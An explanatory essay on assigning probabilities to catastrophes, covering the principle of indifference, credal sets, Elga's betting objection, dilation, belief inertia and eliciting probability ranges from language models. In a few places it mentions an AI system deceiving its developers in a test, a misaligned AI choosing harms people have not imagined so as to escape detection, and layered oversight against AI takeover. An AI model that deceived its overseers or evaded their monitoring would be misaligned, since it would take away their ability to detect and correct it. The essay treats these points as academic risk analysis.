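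Finally, it could mean that all three catastrophes tie in the ranking, with no claim about their probabilities. This avoids the arithmetic but is wrong about A, which clearly belongs last. B and C could tie, since both could have a probability of 0.01. But saying they tie is a stronger claim than "I can't rank them", because the slightest new evidence would break a true tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about preferences.

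### Why the list decides the answer

A partition is a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true. Splitting the pandemic in two changes the partition, and so does switching from probabilities to waiting times, because equal steps on one scale are unequal on the other. The main objection to the principle of indifference is that its results depend on the partition. A charity that works on biosecurity could easily exploit this by listing six kinds of pandemic beside one asteroid impact and one loss of control over AI, which would give pandemics six of the eight equal shares of probability.

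An upper bound on the probability of one catastrophe can depend on how the others are grouped. In an entry for the Future Fund worldview prize, the forum user Dibbu argues that, if advanced AI arrives, the total chance of an existential catastrophe from a list of causes is at most 35%. One of these causes is misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with people's. Dibbu expects about 5.8 other catastrophes on the list to be at least as probable, so misaligned AI can account for at most 1 part in 6.8 of the total, and its probability is at most 0.35 / 6.8, or about 5%. Dibbu thought this bound was too low. The argument doesn't assume that the catastrophes are equally probable, but it still depends on counting them. Grouping the same other catastrophes into half as many categories would raise the bound to about 9%.

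### What defenders reply

One reply is that some partitions are better than others, which works where a physical mechanism singles one out. A die's six faces have the same shape, so it makes sense to give each face a probability of one sixth, and not to give "six" and "not six" a half each. Asteroids arrive from many directions and the Earth rotates, so equal areas of its surface have roughly equal chances of an impact. Oceans cover about 71% of the surface, so an asteroid that hits the Earth has about a 71% chance of landing in one. But no such mechanism determines whether "engineered pandemic" should be one item on a list of catastrophes or two.

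The physicist E. T. Jaynes argued that people facing equivalent problems should give equivalent answers, so a prior for a continuous quantity should keep its form when someone restates the problem in an equivalent way. For a length of completely unknown size, switching from inches to centimetres should make no difference, which requires a prior spread evenly on the logarithmic scale. This argument from units doesn't carry over to probabilities, because they have no units.

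A rule from the statistician Harold Jeffreys comes closer to a solution. It gives the same answer on every scale by deriving the prior from a model of how the data will arise. If the data are a count of catastrophes in a fixed number of centuries, C's average is 0.092. If they are the number of centuries until the first catastrophe, it is 0.047. Neither model is the obvious choice for an event that nobody could observe repeatedly.

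Roger White replied in 2010 that the paradoxes rest on mistaken judgments about evidence. Suppose you have exactly as much reason to expect a pandemic as a loss of control over AI, and exactly as much reason to expect an *accidental* pandemic as a loss of control. Then you seem to have as much reason to expect an accidental pandemic as a pandemic of either kind, which is absurd if a deliberate one is possible. This contradiction arises before anyone assigns a probability, so White concludes that one of the two judgments must be wrong and that the principle of indifference is not to blame.

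*Indifference to Anti-Humean Chances* separates two principles. The weaker one, which Keynes and White hold, requires equal probabilities when the evidence for two possibilities is symmetric. The stronger one, which Richard Pettigrew defends, adds that without evidence every possibility you recognise is symmetric with every other. Only the stronger principle always gives an answer, but that answer changes with how the possibilities are listed. Relying on the weaker principle is a good reply to the charge of inconsistency, but it is much less useful because it doesn't settle whether an advisor should count pandemics once or twice.

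Critics also doubt White's assumption that if your evidence supports A and B equally, and B and C equally, then it supports A and C equally. You may have no more reason to expect B than C only because the evidence for them is hard to compare, and two things that are both hard to compare with a third need not be equal to each other. *Impermissive Bayesianism* concludes that White's defence fails. Others, as Eva mentions, try to rescue the principle by replacing single probabilities with sets of them.

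### Whether the evidence is ever symmetric

Keynes limited the principle of indifference to cases where you know of no reason to think one possibility is more likely than another. The grant-maker's list doesn't meet that condition. Scientists can date the craters that asteroids have left, and there are records of past outbreaks and laboratory accidents, although an engineered pathogen could behave differently from a natural one. There is no such record for loss of control over AI.

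*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* considers three comparisons people have used for AI: animal extinctions, past transformations such as the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed large numbers of people. It argues that none of them bears on whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it. This may go slightly too far, since experience with existing AI systems is at least some evidence about control. Even if the argument is right, it doesn't support equal probabilities, because knowing little about C is no reason to raise the probability of A from one in a million to one in three.

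Real symmetry is easier to find within a single catastrophe than across different ones. If an asteroid is going to hit, an advisor has no reason to think a Tuesday is more likely than a Thursday. But questions like this seldom matter to someone deciding where to spend money.

### Indifference in a layered model of AI risk

Some philosophers have applied equal probabilities to the steps of an argument instead of a list of catastrophes. Cappelen (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, a paper with Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, describes four layers of protection against destruction by AI:

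- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable systems that have the goal of destroying humanity.

Destruction requires all four layers to fail. Its probability is the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. If each layer has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. This result is very sensitive to the 50% figure. It rises to about 66% if each layer's chance of working is 10%, and falls to 0.01% if it is 90%.

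In *What are the odds?*, a commentary on an earlier version of the paper, Grossi (2025) argues that someone who is indifferent about every layer should arrive at more than 6.25%. Oversight could work with or without the help of aligned AI, and if alignment has failed, only the second kind is left. Grossi splits the 50% chance that oversight works equally between the two kinds, which leaves 25%. Oversight then fails 75% of the time, and the probability of destruction becomes 0.5³ × 0.75, or 9.4%. Grossi next adds a third kind, banning the research. The ban has also failed by that stage, so only a third of the 50% remains, and the probability of destruction rises to 10.4%.

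A defender of 6.25% could reject this refinement, because the original 50% was already the chance that oversight works *given that alignment has failed*. Grossi's numbers are also not quite consistent. If aligned AI always provides oversight, and alignment has a 50% chance, then oversight by aligned AI must have at least a 50% chance, but Grossi's division gives it 25%. Still, the disagreement supports Grossi's point that indifference about the layers does not determine a single answer.

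Adding ways to survive that are missing from the list changes the probability much more. A layer for "other survival stories", with a 50% chance, halves the original 6.25% to about 3.1%. If that layer turns out to contain four separate stories with a 50% chance each, the probability falls to 0.39%. The estimates based on indifference now range from 0.39% to 10.4%, a factor of 27, with no new evidence about AI. For the grant-maker, the highest estimate would put C above B's entire range of 0.2% to 3%, while the lowest is near the bottom of that range.

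Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for giving the extra layer a number, or even a range. An advisor could then say only what the probability would be if the other survival stories had some stated chance. Forecasts of what a technology will do have a poor record. Engineers developed the steam engine mainly to pump water out of mines, and Bell Laboratories at first declined to seek a patent on the laser because it saw no use for it in telephony. Unknown survival stories could also affect the known layers. The four known layers already affect each other, since a failed attempt at a ban could leave people with outdated methods of oversight.

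Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, draws a more limited conclusion. A list of ways to survive gives an upper bound on the probability of destruction, because including any omitted way would lower the estimate. Dung's example of an omission is a world with many superhuman AI systems, in which humanity could survive because some of them restrain the others. The traditional method gives a lower bound, and Dung recommends using both methods.

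In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this as a fifth story and agree that their figure is in principle an upper bound. They say their four stories are a useful way to divide up the future, but not the only correct one. They doubt that the overestimate is large, however. They compare their method to predicting whether a friend will miss a party by listing illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter. The list is incomplete, but the real reason is rarely something bizarre. This comparison is too favourable to their list, because people have long experience of why guests miss parties but none of how a civilisation lives with extremely powerful AI.

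The probability that indifference gives also depends on whether someone lists ways to survive or ways to be destroyed. If there are four independent ways to survive, each with a 50% chance of working, and any one is enough, the chance of destruction is 6.25%, but if there are four independent ways to be destroyed, each with a 50% chance of happening, it is 93.75%. Someone who knew nothing would have no reason to prefer one list to the other.

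### Catastrophes missing from the list

The grant-maker's list of three has the same weakness. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides catastrophic events into those people have observed, those they have imagined but not observed, and those nobody has imagined. It argues that nobody can list all the harms that frontier AI could cause, and that probabilities lose much of their meaning when the set of outcomes is unknown. An advisor can't divide probability equally among outcomes without knowing how many there are. If "something else" were added to the list, it would get a probability of one quarter, but only because an unknown number of possibilities had been counted as one.

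Leaving out every catastrophe that has not happened yet is no solution, because it reflects what Carpenter and colleagues call the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record. They propose that one group write detailed scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate each scenario's probability and cost. They model this on a US exercise in which insurers estimated their losses from an imaginary car bomb in Atlanta. The instructions specified the street corner, the wind direction and the amount of radioactive caesium.

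Carpenter and colleagues also calculate how much expected loss an analyst misses by not doing this. Let λ be how often a type of imagined event happens, ξ its average cost, and π the chance that the analyst would have thought of it anyway. On average, the analyst underestimates the expected loss by (1 − π)λξ. For an event that happens once a century and costs $10 billion, the expected loss is $100 million a year. If the analyst has a one in four chance of thinking of it, the average underestimate is $75 million a year.

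Under equal shares, splitting a risk into more scenarios makes it look more probable. If a team replaced "loss of control over AI" with seven detailed scenarios, that risk's total probability would rise from a third to seven ninths. The proposal avoids this by separating the scenarios from the estimates. Each scenario adds only the probability that the underwriters give it, which may be close to zero. If the underwriters are sceptical enough, vivid stories about one risk need not lower the probabilities of the others.

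The proposal is a mathematical model, not the result of a trial, and it assumes that scenario-writing identifies real possibilities. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that writers may favour dramatic or familiar events. A misaligned AI system might even choose harmful actions because people have not imagined them and would be less prepared to detect them.

An advisor can point out some foreseeable omissions from an estimate even without putting a number on them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) splits the probability of an existential outcome from AI into two terms, one for outcomes that involve a specified catastrophe and one for outcomes that do not. The second term includes the possibility that people gradually and permanently lose power without any single disaster. If the grant-maker pictures catastrophe C as a sudden takeover, an estimate for C will leave out this gradual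 loss of power.

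## Giving a range of probabilities

Spreading probability evenly over the range from 0.001 to 0.25 gave catastrophe C an average of 0.126, 0.045 or 0.0055, depending on the scale. An AI advisor can avoid choosing a scale by reporting the range itself. Many philosophers and statisticians think this is the right response to poor evidence, but others think it leads to bad decisions.

### How a credal set works

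A credal set contains every probability distribution that the evidence leaves open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to a committee. Each member has an exact probability for everything, and you have a definite opinion only where all the members agree. An event's lower probability is the lowest that any member gives it, and its upper probability is the highest. For C these are 0.001 and 0.25, so the probability that people keep control is between 0.75 and 0.999.

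The ranges only summarise the set, and they can hide an ordering that all its members share. Suppose the range for an *accidental* engineered pandemic is 0.001 to 0.02. This overlaps with the range of 0.002 to 0.03 for B, which includes both accidental and deliberate pandemics. But every member must give B at least as high a probability as an accidental pandemic alone, so the order of those two is clear. By contrast, some members rank B above C and others rank C above B.

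When new evidence arrives, each member updates separately. They multiply their odds of the event by how many times more likely the evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't. Suppose an AI system deceives its developers in a test, and every member thinks this is twice as likely if people are going to lose control as if they aren't. The member at 0.001 moves to about 0.002 and the member at 0.25 moves to 0.4, so C's new range is about 0.002 to 0.4.

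Ranges can also come from exact probabilities. If B has a probability of 0.01 and C has a probability of 0.1, but nobody knows how the two are related, the chance of at least one is anywhere from 0.1 to 0.11. It is 0.1 if B never happens without C, and 0.11 if they never happen together. An advisor that answers 0.109 has assumed that B and C are independent.

### The argument for ranges

The main argument for ranges goes like this:

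1. Your confidence in a claim should match your evidence for it.
2. Some evidence is too poor to single out one probability.
3. If you give a single probability anyway, you imply that you know more than you do.
4. So you should give a range that covers the probabilities the evidence leaves open.

The argument for giving a range applies even to someone with unlimited computing power, as *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) explains before attacking it. With only your evidence about the stranger's bag of toothpaste and jellyfish, that person would still have no good reason to say 54% rather than 18% or 91%.

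However, scarce evidence can support a specific probability. You know almost nothing about whether the number of people born in 1984 was even, but 50% is clearly the right answer. The second premise therefore has to be about evidence that doesn't support any particular probability, regardless of how much evidence there is. The evidence about Catastrophe C seems to be of this kind, since it has no symmetry like the one between odd and even numbers.

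The third premise is the easiest to dispute. If the evidence doesn't single out a number, perhaps several numbers are reasonable and you may pick any of them. Defenders of ranges need the stronger claim that *every* number would be unjustified. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, points out that the intuition behind this claim counts equally against a very narrow range, such as 0.0100 to 0.0101, and that defenders have no detailed account of how narrow is too narrow. The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield argues that evidence always supports a precise probability, but that people can't always work out which one. If she is right, people need ranges because their reasoning is limited, and a more capable AI advisor would need them less.

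Clifton argues in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities* that most people already accept some imprecision. If a friend told you the chance of rain tomorrow was 0.50496847, you would think the answer silly. Clifton thinks the only remaining question is how imprecise to be in a given case. But a defender of single numbers can reply that the extra digits are silly only because they are useless to you. It would also be silly to give the distance to the station to the nearest millimetre, even though such a distance exists.

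### Ignorance and indifference

Not knowing which of two possibilities is more probable is different from being indifferent between them, which means judging them equally probable. A single number for each possibility can't express this ignorance, because the two numbers will either be equal or rank one possibility above the other.

Weak evidence is enough to rank two catastrophes that have equal probabilities, but it may not be enough when the grant-maker gives each a range. If B and C both have a probability of 0.01 and new evidence raises C's odds by a tenth, C moves to about 0.011 and ranks first. If the grant-maker starts with ranges, the same evidence moves C's range to roughly 0.0011 to 0.27, which still contains all of B's range, so B and C remain unranked.

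*Should you go with your best guess?* (DiGiovanni, 2025) applies this test to a pause in AI development. A pause might give safety research time to catch up, or it might help less careful developers overtake the others. Suppose you can't say which is more likely, even after counting the nearly 34,000 signatures on an open letter for a pause as some evidence in its favour. If the number rises to 40,000, that evidence becomes slightly stronger. It would be odd for 6,000 more signatures to settle which outcome is more likely, but they would if you had previously thought the two exactly equally likely.

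Ranges also allow people to decline both sides of a bet. For someone who gives an engineered pandemic a probability of exactly 0.01, a ticket that pays $100 if the pandemic happens is worth $1. They should be willing to buy it for less and sell it for more. Someone with B's range of 0.002 to 0.03 would buy the ticket below $0.20 and sell it above $3, but could reasonably do neither at prices in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this reluctance as part of suspending judgment.

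### How a range differs from a 90% interval

The language models in Kauk's survey each gave a 90% interval for the probability of an AI catastrophe. This differs from a probability range, although the two look alike. A 90% interval has a 90% chance of containing some unknown true value. To calculate one, you have to decide how likely each possible value is. You can then average the values, weighted by their likelihood, and use the result as a single probability. A probability range doesn't include these weights, so it has no such average.

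Someone who turns C's range of 0.001 to 0.25 into a 90% interval has to assume how likely each probability in the range is, which the range itself doesn't include. If every probability is equally likely, the interval runs from about 0.013 to 0.24. If the probabilities are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, it runs from about 0.0013 to 0.19.

Taking C's range for a 90% interval can also mislead readers in the other direction. They will think there is a 10% chance that the truth lies outside the range, and may assume that the middle values are the most likely. An event that can happen only once may not even have a true probability for the interval to contain.

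### Elga's two bets

Elga's objection to ranges is that nobody has a good account of how someone who has one should act. Suppose your probability of rain tomorrow is 0.1 to 0.8, and you care only about money. You know that someone is about to offer you two bets, one straight after the other:

- The bet against rain wins $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains.
- The bet on rain wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry.

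If you take both bets, you gain $5 whether or not it rains. If p is the probability of rain, the bet against rain is worth 15(1 − p) − 10p = 15 − 25p on average, and the bet on rain is worth 25p − 10. The bet against rain is therefore worth taking if p is below 0.6, and the bet on rain if p is above 0.4, so anyone with a single probability takes at least one.

If your probability of rain ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, the expected value of the bet against rain ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and that of the bet on rain from −$7.50 to $10. Each bet seems optional on its own, so it seems you may refuse both. But taking both guarantees you $5, and Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would pass that up.

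Elga considers several repairs and rejects them. You could bet as if your probability were the midpoint, 0.45. But then you would value a ticket that pays $100 if it rains at exactly $45, and if the evidence can fix a price that precisely, there is little reason to deny that it can fix a probability. You could let each choice narrow your range, so that refusing the bet against rain leaves you with 0.6 to 0.8. But then putting on a rain poncho would make you more confident that it will rain. Or you could plan to take the bet on rain if you refuse the bet against it. But you care only about payoffs, and the payoffs of the bet on rain are the same whether or not you were offered the other bet, so your earlier refusal gives you no reason to take it.

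Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, answers that you can avoid the problem by following a cautious rule and choosing the option whose lowest expected value is highest. If you have taken the bet against rain, adding the bet on rain guarantees you $5, while the expected value of stopping there could be as low as −$5, so you would add it. If you have refused the bet against rain, the expected value of the bet on rain could be as low as −$7.50, so you would refuse it and get nothing. Looking ahead, you see that taking the first bet leads to a certain $5 and refusing it leads to nothing, so you take both bets.

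This reasoning assumes that you know your own probabilities, expect to choose rationally and will remember your earlier choice. Elga's principle doesn't include these conditions, and Chandler argues that Elga has given no reason to insist on the principle without them. Some looser decision rules allow you to refuse both bets even when the conditions hold.

In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) concedes that the cautious rule escapes the original argument, which depended on there being no acceptable rule. But Elga adds that the rule has odd results elsewhere, and sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information.

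In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong. They defend rules that permit but don't require you to refuse both bets. They also note that an argument like Elga's would show that no two goods are ever incomparable. That conclusion seems too strong, which is a good reason to doubt the argument. Still, someone who knowingly passes up a certain $5 seems to have made a mistake, even if each refusal was reasonable on its own.

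### Learning that widens a range

New information can make a range wider, which philosophers call dilation. In *Comparative Opinion Loss*, Eva and Stern give an example with two coins. One is an ordinary coin that you know is fair. The other has a black side and a grey side, and you know nothing about its bias. Your probability of heads is 0.5, and your range for black is 0 to 1. Someone tosses both coins out of sight and then truthfully tells you either "heads if and only if black" or "heads if and only if grey".

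Consider a member of your credal set who gives black the probability b and treats the tosses as independent. If the message is "heads if and only if black", the only possibilities left are heads with black, which had probability 0.5b, and tails with grey, which had probability 0.5(1 − b). The probability of heads is now

0.5b / (0.5b + 0.5(1 − b)) = b.

The new probability of heads can be anything from 0 to 1, because b can. If the message is instead "heads if and only if grey", the probability becomes 1 − b, which has the same range. You therefore know in advance that either message will widen your probability of heads from exactly 0.5 to the full range from 0 to 1.

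Roger White and others consider dilation a decisive objection. If you know you will have no opinion about heads once you are better informed, it seems you should have none now, even though you know the coin is fair. Dilation also explains why the cautious rule can make people avoid information. Before the message, a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails is worth $2.50. After either message, the bet could be worth as little as −$10, so a cautious person would refuse it. They would therefore pay up to $2.50 not to hear the message.

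Defenders of ranges reply that every probability function in the credal set updates reasonably. Someone who is sure that the second coin landed black should become sure of heads on hearing "heads if and only if black". The two messages also leave you in different states, even though the range for heads is the same, because one ties heads to black and the other ties it to grey.

Eva and Stern show that the problem arises even without numbers. Suppose you only compare how likely things are, and you think heads as likely as tails but don't compare black with grey. After hearing "heads if and only if black", you can still think heads and tails equally likely only if you already thought heads with black as likely as tails with grey. Because the first coin is fair, this means thinking black as likely as grey, a comparison you declined to make.

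Anyone who distinguishes ignorance from indifference therefore has to deal with something like dilation. Eva and Stern discuss three ways out, and find a cost in each:

- You can stop treating heads and tails as equally likely, although you know that the coin is fair.
- You can judge black and grey equally likely after all.
- You can accept that knowing you will later have no opinion doesn't require you to give up the opinion you have now.

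Only the last keeps the difference between the two coins in your actual judgments. The problem remains, but the result shows that ranges don't cause it. A defender of single numbers can take the result as a reason to judge black and grey equally likely.

Dilation is less troubling when you know something about how the new information relates to the question. Suppose an AI advisor gives a claim a probability of exactly 0.5, and then a test supports the claim. If the test's accuracy is somewhere between 50% and 90%, the new range is 0.5 to 0.9. The probability has widened into a range, but only in the direction the test supports.

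### Ranges that never narrow

A range can also stay the same no matter how much evidence you get, which philosophers call belief inertia. Suppose you know nothing about a coin's bias, and your credal set contains every possible opinion about it. Then you see 500 heads in 1,000 tosses. Most people would now give heads a probability close to 0.5, but your range is still 0 to 1, because the set includes opinions so firm that 1,000 tosses hardly change them. The philosopher James Joyce, a leading defender of ranges, accepts this result. He thinks someone who knows nothing about the coin also doesn't know how its tosses should change their opinion.

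Excluding the most extreme starting probabilities doesn't ensure that the range narrows. Vallinder proves that every value inside the starting range can remain in the range after any finite number of tosses. Suppose the starting range for heads is 0.1 to 0.9. One probability function in the set might start at 0.85 and respond to new tosses as if it already reflected 5,100 heads in 6,000 tosses. After 500 heads in 1,000 more, its probability is 5,600/7,000, or 0.8. For any longer series of tosses, the set contains one that changes even more slowly.

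Limiting how stubborn the members can be does narrow the range. If each member's starting opinion counts for no more than ten tosses, then after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses they all give heads a probability between 500/1,010 and 510/1,010, or about 0.495 to 0.505. But the evidence about the coin gives no reason to choose ten as the limit.

Vallinder argues that belief inertia affects almost every claim. If a credal set has to contain every distribution that the evidence leaves open, then before any evidence arrives, every claim that could be true or false has a range of 0 to 1. Matching your probability to a known chance would narrow the range, but you need a theory to work out the chance, and that theory also starts with a range of 0 to 1. Vallinder concludes that a range would narrow only if the evidence logically proved or disproved the claim. By this standard, an AI advisor couldn't even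 rank the asteroid last, because observations of its orbit don't logically prove that it will miss.

One repair is to remove members of the set that gave a very low probability to something that then happened. But the order in which evidence arrives can then affect the result, and the set can end up empty. A simpler repair is to let people choose a narrower starting set and accept that no choice is uniquely correct. Vallinder finds this promising, but it weakens the original case for ranges, which was that single numbers go beyond the evidence. A third option is to weight the members. After the 1,000 tosses, you could be more confident that the probability of heads is between 0.48 and 0.52 than that it is above 0.6. Vallinder likes this idea too, though its details still need work.

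C's range can move, but it has a milder form of the same problem. If all the members agree on the strength of a piece of evidence, they all multiply their odds by the same factor, so the ratio between the highest and lowest odds never changes. Suppose people found evidence that is 100 times as likely if they will keep control as if they will lose it. C's range would fall to about 0.00001 to 0.0033, which is much more reassuring. But its highest and lowest odds would still differ by a factor of 333, and the range would still overlap with B's.

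### Why 0.25 and not 0.26?

The evidence doesn't single out the endpoints of a range any more than it singles out one probability. C's endpoints come from two groups of 11 people, and other recruits would probably have given different figures. If an arbitrary 0.1 is a problem, an arbitrary 0.001 and an arbitrary 0.25 may be problems too.

DiGiovanni admits that the exact ends of the range are arbitrary and attributes this to vagueness. Just as some piles of sand are borderline heaps, some probabilities are borderline reasonable. Exact ends are a simplification that makes calculation possible. DiGiovanni argues that having to make some arbitrary choices doesn't justify making all of them arbitrarily.

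How much the exact ends of a range matter depends on how it is used. Moving the top of C's range from 0.25 to 0.26, or even down to 0.1, doesn't change how C compares with B. C would clearly rank first only if the bottom of its range rose thirtyfold, to above 0.03. With single numbers, a much smaller change can reverse the order. If B is at 0.016, lowering C from 0.017 to 0.015 moves it below B. But if a funder acts whenever the upper probability exceeds 0.25, raising the top of the range from 0.25 to 0.26 is enough to trigger action.

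Taking the midpoint is still arbitrary, because there is more than one way to take it. Suppose C requires AI to become powerful enough to escape control and then actually to escape it, and each step has a probability between about 0.032 and 0.5. Multiplying the two lowest values and the two highest gives C a range of about 0.001 to 0.25, with a midpoint of 0.126. Multiplying the midpoints of the two steps instead gives about 0.07.

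### One number, and how easily it would move

An AI advisor that is a precise Bayesian, with a single probability for every claim, can be just as open about poor evidence. It might say, "My probability for C is 0.05, and I expect a year of good research to move it by a factor of three, up or down." The second half describes the estimate's resilience.

Your present probability has to equal the average of your possible future probabilities, weighted by how likely each one is. If you expected your probability to rise on average, you should raise it now. For example, if research will move the estimate from 0.05 to either 0.15 or 0.0167, the chance that it moves up must be 1 in 4, because 0.25 × 0.15 + 0.75 × 0.0167 ≈ 0.05.

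A single estimate such as 0.05 has advantages over a range. The grant-maker can use it directly in a calculation and can see how much a research project might change that estimate. A range can also leave out what the advisor believes. An advisor that thinks 0.05 is much more plausible than 0.2 can't convey this by saying "0.001 to 0.25". Precise forecasts also have a good record on geopolitical questions, where the evidence is often unclear. DiGiovanni replies that success on such questions doesn't show that anyone can be equally precise about the distant future.

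But a resilient estimate doesn't always have much evidence behind it. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, months of debate barely changed the estimates of either the superforecasters or the experts, so members of both groups could have called their very different estimates resilient. An estimate may also be stable because nobody expects relevant evidence to turn up. The advisor still has to justify its starting number, since two advisors could read the same evidence, give C probabilities of 0.01 and 0.1, and expect research to move each by the same factor.

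Precise Bayesians can also argue that everyone has a best guess, because anyone would name a number if forced to. DiGiovanni answers that the number you would give under pressure need not be what you believe. If ranges leave two options unranked, you can choose between them for other reasons, such as a duty to address an existing wrong.

This disagreement matters a great deal to people who want to improve the distant future. If the long-term effects of every option have very wide ranges, there may be no reason to think any option is better than another. DiGiovanni takes this possibility seriously. The forum post *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, which has the same title as Elga's article, agrees with Elga and dismisses the worry because it depends on ranges.

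### Reporting without betting

An AI advisor that reports to a grant-maker doesn't have to take Elga's bets. Elga's argument is about how a rational person may act on a range of probabilities, and here the grant-maker acts. If the argument is right, the grant-maker needs a single probability, but it doesn't follow that the advisor has to supply one.

Even Elga's view leaves room for reporting ranges. It requires every perfectly rational person to have precise probabilities, but allows such people to have different ones given the same evidence. An advisor that agreed with Elga could report that reasonable probabilities for C run from 0.001 to 0.25. The range would describe the opinions that the evidence permits, and the advisor could add its own estimate and its resilience without contradicting itself.

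Keeping the opinions separate also avoids a distortion, because averaging can make two catastrophes appear linked when every expert thinks they are independent. Suppose one expert gives B a probability of 0.002 and C a probability of 0.001, another gives them 0.03 and 0.25, and both think the catastrophes are independent. The average probabilities are 0.016 for B and 0.126 for C, so the chance of both would be about 0.002 if they were independent. But the average of the experts' probabilities for both is about 0.0038, which implies that the catastrophes are linked.

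Belief inertia and arbitrary endpoints remain problems even for an advisor that only reports. The advisor can say that its lower endpoint, 0.001, was the estimate of a group of skeptics, most of them superforecasters, and the grant-maker can then judge how far to trust them. It can't defend 0.001 as the lowest probability that the evidence logically allows, because by that standard every range would be 0 to 1.

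## Getting honest ranges out of a language model

An AI advisor can give loss of control over AI a range of 0.001 to 0.25 because two groups of people published estimates. For many other catastrophes there are no such estimates, so the advisor has to produce a range itself. Researchers have obtained ranges by asking a model for one, by comparing several models, and by training one model in several slightly different ways. The resulting ranges are hard to check when the event is a catastrophe. Rewarding a model for an honest range is also hard, because the usual ways of grading forecasts don't work on ranges.

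### Asking for a lower and an upper probability

The simplest way to get a range from a language model is to ask for one. In *Verbalizing LLM’s Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) list the possible answers to a question and ask the model for "the smallest probability you consider plausible" and "the largest probability you consider defensible" for each one. They require the lower probabilities to total no more than 1.

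A program then checks whether the reply is coherent. If exactly one answer is right, the probabilities of all the answers add up to 1. Such probabilities fit inside the ranges only if the lower ends total at most 1 and the upper ends total at least 1. Yang and colleagues check only the lower ends, because their score uses nothing else, and they repeat the prompt until the reply passes. The score measures the model's ignorance about the question as a whole:

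score = 1 − (sum of the lower probabilities).

One of their examples is the question of which country hosted the 2019 Cricket World Cup. England and Wales hosted it together. Suppose a model gives England and Wales probabilities of 0.45 to 0.5 each and India 0 to 0.05. The lower ends total 0.9, so the score is 0.1, and the model is close to indifferent between two good answers. If it gives England and Wales 0.1 to 0.8 each and India 0 to 0.5, the lower ends total 0.2, so the score is 0.8, and the model has little basis for an answer. With single numbers, it might have given England and Wales 0.5 each in both cases.

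The score is a shortcut for a more exact measure, the width of the widest range for any group of answers. Ten answers form 1,024 groups, so finding the widest range takes a lot of calculation. The width of a group's range is 1 minus both the lower probability of the group and the lower probability of everything outside it. Each of these two lower probabilities is at least the sum of the lower probabilities of the individual answers it covers, so no group can have a range wider than the score.

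For a yes/no question, the score is the width of the range. C's lower probabilities are 0.001 for "yes" and 0.75 for "no", so its score is 1 − (0.001 + 0.75) = 0.249. B scores 0.028 and A scores 0.000001. But width is a poor measure of ignorance about rare events. A range from 0.000001 to 0.01 is less than 0.01 wide, but its upper end is 10,000 times its lower end.

The coherence check also does very little for a single catastrophe. It rejects a range whose bottom is above its top, but 0.001 to 0.25, 0.2 to 0.3 and 0 to 1 all pass. A stricter check would compare related events, and would reject an advisor's answers if its upper probability for an accidental engineered pandemic were higher than its upper probability for an engineered pandemic of any kind.

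### Several models, or possibility values

Yang and colleagues also build ranges from single numbers. They ask several models, or the same model five times, for one probability per answer, and use the lowest and highest as the ends of the range.

Repeated runs of one model are a doubtful source of ranges, because their spread depends partly on settings that control the randomness of the output. Garces Arias, Rodemann and Heumann (2025), in *The Geometry of Creative Variability*, had four small models write 100,000 stories under five such settings. Depending on the model, the choice of setting accounted for 39% to 72% of the measured uncertainty. The study tested stories rather than probability estimates, but a range that widens when someone turns up the randomness is a poor summary of the evidence.

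Another variant uses possibility values. The model rates how plausible each answer is, from 0 for impossible to 1 for fully plausible, and does the same for the possibility that the right answer isn't on the list. The values don't have to add up to 1. The score is the second-highest value divided by the highest, so values of 0.8 and 0.6 give 0.75, and values of 0.8 and 0.1 give 0.125. This suits an incomplete list of catastrophes because the model can rate "something else" as fully plausible without lowering its rating for a pandemic.

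### What the tests found

Nobody knows how uncertain a model ought to be about an ordinary question, so Yang and colleagues first invented a task with uncertainty they could control. GPT-5-mini had to work out the rule connecting pairs of words and apply it to a new word. The rule moved each letter 13 places along the alphabet and then brought the last letter to the front, so that APPLE became RNCCY. The researchers added randomness by putting some letters of the example answers in lower case, and reduced the model's ignorance of the rule by showing it more pairs.

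With 80 pairs and increasing randomness, the model's plain confidence in its answer fell steadily, but its ranges stayed about equally wide. A measure of ignorance should behave this way, because the added uncertainty came from the random letters. A second test fixed the randomness at 25% and varied the number of pairs. As the model saw more pairs, it made fewer mistakes and its ranges narrowed, but its plain confidence did not improve to match. Possibility values behaved like something between the ranges and plain confidence, since they reacted somewhat to the randomness.

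The tests on real questions used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 200 questions from each of three collections and five repetitions. Each figure below is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Random scores would give 0.5.

| Model | Questions | Width of range | Plain confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | MMLU-Pro | 0.862 | 0.859 |
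| GPT-5 | MAQA | 0.771 | 0.758 |
| GPT-5 | AmbigQA | 0.771 | 0.776 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MMLU-Pro | 0.786 | 0.733 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MAQA | 0.730 | 0.689 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AmbigQA | 0.713 | 0.669 |

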